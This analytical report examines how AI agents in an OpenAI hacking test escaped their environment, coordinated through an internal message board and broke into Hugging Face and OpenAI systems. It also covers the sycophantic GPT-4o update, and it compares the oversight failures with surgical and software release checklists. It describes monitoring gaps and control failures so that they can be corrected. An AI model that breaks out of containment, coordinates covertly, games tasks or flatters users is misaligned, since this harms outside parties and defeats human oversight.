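| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test | On-call staff advised against the need to stop; whose decision it was is not published | Not published |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Responders took the service offline | To the maker of the software |
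| 7 July | Engineers had closed the security holes they knew about | Somebody let the tests resume; not published who | Not published |
| 11–13 July | Nothing published suggests that anyone knew of the intrusion | Nobody had a reason to | Nowhere |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Nobody had linked it to the test | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
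| 19–21 July | Responders traced a new alert to the test, and a day later linked it to the break-in | Incident responders, who stopped the test | To Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI has not published the rule its on-call staff followed on any of these dates. Its two published frameworks apply only in part to internal models, and the public summary of its incident response plan calls for containment only "if necessary". Without the internal text, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff followed a bad rule, misread a good one, or had gradually departed from the written rules in their daily work, a process called practical drift.

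### The observation in May

The internal team noticed the message board about a month before the June alert and more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether it reported what it saw. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know the message board existed, so either the team didn't report it or the people it told didn't recognize its importance. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that its researchers constantly work to fix. A report that an agent had found another shortcut might not have seemed like a security issue.

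Two employees had emailed top executives a more general warning months before the incident, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. 杨's Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that the emails were about weak monitoring of the newest models during tests, and that the two employees saw no extra controls afterwards. Other employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made most of the day-to-day security decisions.

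Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. The two employees had a channel, since their emails reached executives who could have changed the tests. But no published rule required those executives to look into the warning or record why they decided not to act on it.

### The alert of 27 June

The alert was for a port sweep, a scan of a network for open connections. Responders linked it to agents in the hacking test that were using an internal service to post messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

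OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that scanning a network is normal for a model asked to hack something, so the staff thought finding the source of the alert was enough. But knowing the source doesn't establish that the activity is harmless. A responder would also need to ask whether the agents were scanning anything outside their assigned target, and whether the test's designers had meant them to talk to each other. The staff may have asked both questions, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was required to.

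The word "advised" suggests that someone other than the on-call staff made the decision, perhaps the researchers who were running the test and wanted its results. OpenAI does not say who made it. A rule that stops the test unless a named security lead agrees in writing to continue would have produced a record of the decision, whatever the outcome.

The finding also seems not to have reached the leaders in charge of incident response. Eight days later, they did not know about the message board, although responders had come across it on 27 June. This assumes that OpenAI is not describing the June investigation with knowledge it gained later.

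### The restart on 7 July

Heavy activity by the agents took down the internal service late on 4 July. During the recovery on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user with lasting access and other signs of a serious compromise. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July they closed the routes they had found, and they told the software's maker about the flaw. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July the agents were on the internet again.

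The team found the vulnerability, closed it, rebuilt the system and warned the vendor, which was a competent response by the usual standards of computer security. But these steps address a flaw in software, and the intruder was a model that OpenAI was about to switch back on. Nobody had yet worked out why the model had broken into the service, so there was no reason to expect that it wouldn't try again.

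OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. The leaders responsible did not know the board existed, and within two days the agents had made a new one. The team that had watched an agent use the first board in May could have warned the leaders if the restart procedure had included asking the researchers who knew the model.

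OpenAI hasn't publicly said who approved the restart or what conditions they set. In its August plan, the company promises to clarify who may approve restoring a system after an incident, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

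At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led to the discovery. By then the agents had turned to the company's own infrastructure, and OpenAI writes that this activity triggered its response. It describes no earlier alarm about the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that, during its own investigation, it had already replaced two of these credentials and found the address of an OpenAI system.

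Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. The week before, they had needed less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to control of several groups of machines. Investigating for an afternoon is fast when the intruder is human, but it gave these agents nearly half the time they had needed at Hugging Face.

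Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July staff had reported that every job involving that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Whoever has clear authority to stop a model also needs a complete list of where it is running.

### How much was hindsight

OpenAI argues that some of the early signals became clear only with hindsight. It writes in the technical report that the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account that they "should have".

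OpenAI can fairly argue that the attack on Hugging Face was hard to foresee. It calls the attack the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking anyone without authorisation, and few people would have predicted that a test would end this way. That defence is weaker for the decision in June not to stop the test, because nobody needs to predict what agents will do next to stop a test in which they are already doing something unplanned. It is weakest for the monitoring, since two employees had apparently complained about it beforehand.

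Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, later gave Axios a more balanced explanation. Chen said that the models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, and that the company could also change some things internally.

### Why the production safeguards were missing

The models OpenAI's customers use have several safeguards: classifiers that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within the task, and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran the hacking test without these safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, in line with its Preparedness Framework, so it had to rely mostly on the isolated test environment for protection. OpenAI had tested that environment, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody knew about.

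This explains the missing classifiers, since a filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors. A monitor that only watches would have left the scores intact. OpenAI already had automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and ran them on many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its monitoring had concentrated on coding work, so it looks as though nobody had been assigned to check what the monitoring covered.

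According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident to catch this kind of behaviour and then tested them on the same incident. The June alert came much earlier, two weeks before the break-in, and made no difference. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get.

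Checking the test might also have helped. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who made the test have claimed that some are impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. Removing the unsolved tasks would have made the test safer, but a new model's first solution to such a task is evidence of progress. An evaluator could reasonably keep them and either limit effort or have a person review any run that goes on too long without success.

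### New rules for stopping

OpenAI's August plan adds a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan and centralises the response. The company explains that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The protocol will set out:

- which behaviours staff must escalate, by severity
- how an alert or an employee's observation reaches the right people
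- which teams must take part
- who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart

The planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders had evidence of at least the second on 27 June, so the new protocol would probably not have left the decision to the on-call staff. But OpenAI wrote much of the protocol in the future tense, and it has not published the severity levels.

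Monitoring is further along. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have the 30 minutes described earlier to disprove the alarm. Even if both limits are met, an hour could pass between the discovery and the pause, compared with five and a half hours in July. OpenAI was also working on tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and to halt every test of a given type at once.

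The 30-minute rule needs a definition of a false alarm. The responders in June correctly traced the port sweep to a hacking test. One engineer might call that a false alarm because no outside attacker was involved, while another might call it a true alarm about a model. Under the first reading, the rule would have let the test continue.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. The new arrangements were soon tested again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, that the kill switch failed, and that OpenAI paused training again. Having a runbook that assigns the kill switch to the right person doesn't help if the switch doesn't work, and the only good way to find that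 out beforehand is to use the switch in a drill.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by November OpenAI's research systems could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. The automatic stop removes the judgement that went wrong in June, but only for this kind of event. In all other cases, the 35 seconds start only when someone orders a stop.

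### Deadlines for disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour and set out how it would handle future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure for Axios. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Public report due |
|---|---|
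| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving other companies | No fixed deadline |

OpenAI can delay the details for security, to meet legal duties, or to let others fix a flaw first, although it may publish an early notice. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have gone on the third track, so the deadlines cover the cases that are easiest to report. OpenAI announced that incident one day after recognising it and published the technical report five weeks later.

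Even so, the procedure is an improvement for the smaller cases, which are the easiest for a company to keep to itself. The oldest of the six happened in October 2025, when a model uploaded a user's material to a public website without asking. OpenAI disclosed the incident eleven months later. In another, agents used the same internal service as a message board to trade answers during training. An employee who sees something like that now has a defined place to report it, which the team in May may not have had.

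Employees who think the reviewers wrongly kept a case quiet can appeal to senior leadership. This appeal is weak if leadership is the problem, as it was in the two employees' account of their emails. A route to the board would be stronger, like the one Anthropic has for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Safety cases before training

The guidelines for safety cases, which OpenAI published on 28 September, go further than the other changes because they give several people the power to stop a training run. A safety case should cover how the model has been trained to behave, how well its environment contains it and how staff monitor it. The most detailed press account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. It has these steps:

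1. The training team writes the safety case before it starts or continues a run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them alone can veto the run.
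4. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected training takes effect at once.

Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership can launch a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. With the individual veto, leadership can't override an objection from the head of safety. The dissent report is useful because it makes disagreement part of someone's job, so an engineer assigned to look for problems doesn't need courage to report one.

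OpenAI also wants to hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. It wants auditors to have enough access to check the safety case. After a serious incident, staff should investigate the root cause, keep colleagues informed and publish the findings, and employees can ask to see the original logs.

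The fifth step would have mattered most in the summer's events. The compromise that responders found on 5 July was a new security hole, so restarting would have meant revising the argument that the environment was safe. The fourth step would have changed nothing in June, because the staff acknowledged the alert and decided to carry on. The guidelines cover training runs, but the Hugging Face intrusion came out of a test. Unless OpenAI asks for a similar argument before a dangerous evaluation, the team running one could still begin without writing it down.

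OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. When it published the recommendations, it was putting them into effect internally and expected to change them over the following weeks.

### The outside investigation

Critics had asked for openness from the start. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, met OpenAI's executives in July and called for "radical transparency". He asked for the details to be released for others to study and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes Brockman avoiding journalists' questions two days after the disclosure. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was over, and later published one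 in considerable detail.

The outside investigations were narrower than the incident called for. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour and published their own findings. CrowdStrike, a security company, worked with OpenAI's outside lawyers and checked the technical findings. OpenAI kept the review of its own processes and operating practices in-house, and had not finished it in August. Independent experts have therefore reported on why the agents acted as they did, but the only account of why people let the test continue comes from OpenAI's staff.

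METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In this case, an investigator would need to interview the on-call staff, read the messages they sent on 27 June and find out who approved the restart. OpenAI, which is facing a lawsuit, could object that staff will be less candid with an outsider whose report might be used in court. Agreeing in advance how the investigator may use what staff say could address that concern, so it is a weak reason to let the company investigate its own executives.

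### The dismissals in October

Soon afterwards, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on these problems. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. OpenAI confirmed the firings on 9 October and said the reason was a "breach of trust".

Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the firings in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not elaborate. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead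 of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable. Board members and senior executives knew about this, and Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press.

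The two accounts conflict most directly on whether the policies were clear. OpenAI could settle part of this dispute by publishing its rules on sharing information with evaluators and the date they took effect, without disclosing anything personal about the three researchers. Until it does, outsiders have no good way to judge who is right. The company may have evidence that it cannot discuss, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct.

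The effect on reporting doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. An engineer who notices something odd in a test may be safe in flagging it, but will weigh the risk before discussing it with METR. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to an outside evaluator, so staff who work with one depend on their employer's rules. The letter asks OpenAI to state those rules clearly.

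### Embedded assessors

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The letter urged the company to keep that promise.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, can redact confidential information. It can also ask them to delay publication.

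Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. An assessor whose scope covers only model behaviour would be in much the same position as METR and Redwood were in August. To examine a decision like the one on 27 June, it would need the alert logs, the on-call staff's messages and permission to ask the staff why they let the test run.

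## Checklists and sign-offs, in surgery and in software releases

When OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June alert to a hacking test, no published rule required them to ask whether the agents were scanning machines outside their target. A checklist makes people ask such questions every time, even when they are tired or rushed, and a sign-off makes one person accountable for the result. The best evidence on whether this works comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduced checklists.

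### The WHO trial

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist based on World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the difficult steps and the likely blood loss. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the needle and sponge counts.

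Eight hospitals took part, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent and the death rate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

The trial was not randomised. The researchers expected staff to carry the new habits into any rooms in the same hospital without the checklist, so they compared each hospital with its own earlier results. With this design, some other improvement could look like an effect of the checklist. They kept the study under a year to limit this risk, and the overall result held up when they left out any single hospital.

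How the checklist worked is less clear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the cut. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 per cent to only 57 per cent. Complications also fell at two hospitals where this share did not change. One already completed all six steps for 94 per cent of patients, and its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The other never completed all six for anyone, before or after, and its rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Timely antibiotics, which went from 30 to 96 per cent of patients there, probably explain much of that second fall.

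The improvement at the first hospital must have come from something else. It may have been the team briefings, which nobody measured, or chance, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the new checklist either way.

### The Ontario study

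Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this as a natural experiment. For each hospital, it compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist with another starting three months after.

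| | WHO trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| Source of the complication figures | Trained data collectors who followed the patients | Administrative health records |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

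Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which is about what chance would produce among 101 hospitals.

### Why the results differed

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who co-authored the WHO trial, replied that the Ontario study was too small to tell whether checklists reduce deaths. He pointed out that deaths did fall by 9 per cent, and that a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where almost nobody dies. He is right that the study cannot rule out a modest benefit, since its margin of error runs from a fall in deaths of about 20 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent. But the WHO trial reported a fall of nearly half, and a study of more than 200,000 operations should have found an effect of that size if there was one.

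Gawande's stronger argument is that many Ontario teams probably weren't using the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but nobody checked. He compares this to a drug trial in which the researchers don't know whether the patients took the drug. He writes that British hospitals reported almost universal adoption after a mandate, but observers saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9 per cent of cases.

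Later video research supports him on self-reporting. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 45 operations in a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. Staff had recorded 89 per cent of the checklist items as complete, but the video showed them completing 47 per cent. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Silent checks therefore scored as missed, but saying things aloud is the point of this checklist. Half of the pauses before the first cut lasted about 40 seconds or less. New staff joined during operations, and nobody repeated the checklist for them.

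The person who records that the checklist is complete usually belongs to the team that was supposed to complete it. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, note that this person may also be under pressure to report good compliance. They discuss a Belgian study of 212 procedures in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. A junior nurse is unlikely to insist on the checklist if the senior surgeon is impatient to start.

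Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, attributes most of the difference to how hospitals introduced the checklist. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he argues that its real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and that hospitals need training and a good deal of support to achieve this. He contrasts Ontario with a Michigan project to reduce infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins). In Michigan, each hospital's chief executive had to sign a commitment, each team had to include a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and staff trained for five months before they began. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* reports that the infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

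The WHO trial had some of the same support. Each hospital had a local project leader, the backing of its managers and a visit from the researchers, who also told it where its care was falling short. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals used some special intervention or educational programme, so what Gawande calls "weak implementation" still involved some effort. Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiasm made a difference by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that waited, and found that the early adopters did no better. This counts against Leape's explanation, though early adoption is a poor measure of how well a team works together.

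The design of the studies may explain the rest. Ontario's complication rate was already about a third of the WHO trial's, partly because most patients there went home the same day, so there was less to improve. Studies that find a benefit are also more likely to be published. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, reviewed three analyses that pooled earlier studies. All three found fewer deaths and complications with the checklist, but he rated confidence in them "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and checked for publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational.

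The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* describes the only two randomised trials of the surgical checklist. In an Indian hospital, 700 patients had surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths fell significantly, but the total complication rate did not, and the surgical teams knew which patients were in the checklist group. In Norway, 4,475 patients had surgery as two hospitals introduced the checklist one specialty at a time, in random order. Complications fell, but the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which staff had not followed the checklist. If teams skip the checklist mostly in difficult emergencies, leaving those cases out makes it look better than it is.

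The studies suggest that the surgical checklist helps when teams use it properly, though probably by less than the WHO trial found, and that ordering teams to use it helps much less. An AI company that wants to know whether its release checklist works should therefore watch some reviews or rerun some tests, because a 98 per cent completion rate reported by the teams themselves is weak evidence that they did the work.

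### Google's launch checklist

Software companies have adapted checklists to much faster work. Google has launched up to 70 products and features in a week, by its own broad definition of a launch. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how a team of launch coordination engineers reviewed these launches. The team belonged to site reliability engineering, the department that keeps Google's services running. Putting reliability first, the engineers advised the developers, audited the product and signed off on launches they judged safe.

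Each question on Google's checklist leads to a task. If the product stores data, the developers must set up backups, and the checklist links to the instructions. If somebody could abuse the service, they must limit how many requests each user can make, using an existing Google tool. The surgical checklist mostly asks a team to confirm and discuss things, whereas Google's also tells people what to do when the answer is no.

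The hard part of Google's launch checklist was keeping it short. Google had learned that engineers tend to get around any process they find too burdensome, especially just before a deadline. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval. Google later required that each question's importance be justified, ideally by pointing to an earlier launch that went wrong, and that each instruction be concrete and practical. Once or twice a year, someone checked the whole list for obsolete items.

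Google also had a short version for low-risk launches. A feature that needed no new server programs and would raise traffic by less than 10 per cent, for example, went through an almost trivial checklist. By 2008, 30 per cent of reviews were for low-risk launches, which left the engineers more time for the others. A new launch engineer needed about six months of training to understand the reasons for the questions.

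After the sign-off, most launches went out in stages. Engineers put the new version on a few machines, watched it, then extended it to one data centre and finally to the rest. If the new version failed at any stage, the software automatically restored the old one. Releasing in stages gave engineers a second chance to catch problems the reviewers had missed.

By Google's own account, the difficulty of launching even a small service had become "a legend" inside the company by 2009, despite the launch engineers' efforts to cut bureaucracy. Google later turned the checklist into an automated self-service tool that other teams reused, according to the summary of a talk by Kirsch (2017), *Reliable Launches at Scale*. No one has published a before-and-after study of launch failures, so the evidence for this checklist is Google's own experience, which is weaker than the evidence from either hospital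 study.

The rule about earlier failures also suits Google better than it suits a company worried about biological weapons. A question about a catastrophe that has never happened would be hard to justify with a previous launch, and would be among the first removed in a yearly cleanup. A safety team could instead justify the question with a near miss or a test result.

### Error budgets

A sign-off depends on somebody's judgement shortly before a launch, when the pressure to agree is greatest. Google's error budgets move part of that argument to an earlier date. A team first sets a service level objective, a target for how reliably its service should work. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

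error budget = 1 − service level objective

With a target of 99.9 per cent, the budget is 0.1 per cent. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If traffic is steady, a release that broke half of all requests would use up the budget in about 80 minutes.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), in Google's site reliability workbook, is a model policy for an imaginary online game. If the game has used more than its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team stops all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, the team must write a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority task to fix the cause. Disagreements about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. The policy also sets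 a date, about a year later, for the team to review it.

The rule makes it easier to stop a release because the engineer who blocks it only has to show that the number is over the limit, without proving that this particular release is dangerous. Thurgood adds that the policy is meant to give developers permission to work on reliability when the figures show that they should, rather than to punish them.

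In practice, a freeze comes late. Google Cloud (2018) calls it a drastic last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability. It also gives an example of gradual escalation at Google. Automatic alerts first warn the reliability engineers, who then ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only once the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

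Error budgets suit frequent, countable and fairly minor failures, such as failed moves in a game, which players can retry. They don't suit failures such as a model giving complete instructions for making a pathogen, because no number of those is acceptable. But a deployment team could set a budget for the systems around the model, such as the minutes per month that its misuse monitoring may be down or the number of flagged accounts that may wait more than a day for an investigator. A team that used up its budget would have to repair the monitoring before releasing anything else.

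### Checklists for AI ethics

Before most of the present safety frameworks existed, Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 AI practitioners to design a checklist for fairness, meaning whether a system treats some groups worse than others (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). The practitioners said that fairness work at their companies was mostly informal and depended on individuals who cared about it. A checklist could make that work a regular process and support those individuals' requests for more time.

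The practitioners also feared that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking, that a list would make fairness look like a technical problem with a simple solution, and that teams under pressure to ship would neglect the extra work. They preferred items that started a discussion and fitted the way their teams already worked.

The study recorded people's hopes and fears but did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer. Some of the fears have since proved reasonable. The Copenhagen recordings show box-ticking in practice, and the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were still struggling to get attention from teams with a launch date. The preference for discussion also has a weakness, because people can have the right discussion and then launch anyway, as happened with an OpenAI release in 2025.

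### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two post-mortems.

OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its successor, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the review in enough detail for readers to follow the decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage.

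OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One was a new reward signal in training, based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update then went through these checks:

| Check | Result | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Counted in favour |
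| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No problem reported | Could have blocked it |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Decided the matter |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | Did not block it |
| A test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. After talking to the model, some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly wrong, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but research on the subject had not yet led to a test that every release had to pass.

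OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, when the figures looked good. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Nobody had settled beforehand how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch, so OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the figures, and it went with the figures.

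The numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the measures in its trial with users. The model's fault, a learned tendency to please people, would therefore raise its score on that measure. The testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

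OpenAI noticed the problem after monitoring the full release for two days. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A slower release, of the kind Google describes, could have exposed far fewer of them to the problem, provided that someone read their complaints as well as their ratings.

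After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Reviewers would have to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, who would give direct feedback.
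- OpenAI would announce small updates too, and list their known limitations.

The second promise directly addresses what went wrong. OpenAI had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block launches. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, who reads their reports, or who may overrule the testers. At the next launch, the same people could weigh a vague worry against good figures and reach the same decision.

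OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. Google's experience suggests, however, that a short review for small changes is useful if the company defines "small" by something it can check beforehand, such as traffic or new server programs. An update with a new reward signal would not count as small under any sensible definition, however minor its expected effects.

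### An illustration: nine checks for an imaginary model

The following example of a release gate, a set of checks that a model must pass before release, uses an invented company, model and limits. The company wants to release the model, called Larch, to the public through a chat application. Each check has one owner, as in a responsibility matrix, and somebody outside the owner's reporting line signs it off. Larger companies make this separation part of what they call the three lines model.

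| Check | Trigger | Evidence | Limit | Owner; signer | Stop rule | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same build | Engineers freeze the release candidate | Digital fingerprints of the model, its instructions and its classifiers | No difference between what was tested and what will ship | Release engineer; security lead | Release software rejects the build | On any change |
| 2. Dangerous abilities | Every new candidate | Biology and hacking tests on a version that does not refuse | Above 50% on either, check 3 applies | Evaluation lead; outside evaluator | An unfinished test counts as above 50% | After 90 days, or with new tools |
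| 3. Attacks on safeguards | A score above 50% in check 2 | 400 attempts by outside testers to get a dangerous answer | Success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence | Safeguards lead; head of security testing | No release until engineers fix the flaw and 500 new attempts all fail | After 60 days, or on any classifier change |
| 4. Harmless requests | Every new classifier | 10,000 ordinary requests | No more than 2% blocked | Product manager; head of research data | No general release; vetted users only | On any classifier change |
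| 5. Sycophancy | Any new training | 1,000 conversations in which the user is mistaken or upset | No more than 1 percentage point worse than the current model | Behaviour lead; head of user safety | No trial with users | On any new training |
| 6. Expert judgement | Any new training | Written verdicts from eight testers, after four hours each | No more than one "hold" | Lead tester; head of safety | No user gets the model, whatever the ratings | After 30 days |
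| 7. Monitoring | Ten days before launch, then continuously | 200 planted violations; a log of downtime | At least 190 caught; no more than 40 minutes down in four weeks | Monitoring lead; security lead | No new releases until repaired | Every four weeks |
| 8. Off switch | Ten days before launch | An unannounced night drill | Old model restored within 15 minutes | On-call manager; head of infrastructure | Model stays inside the company | After 90 days |
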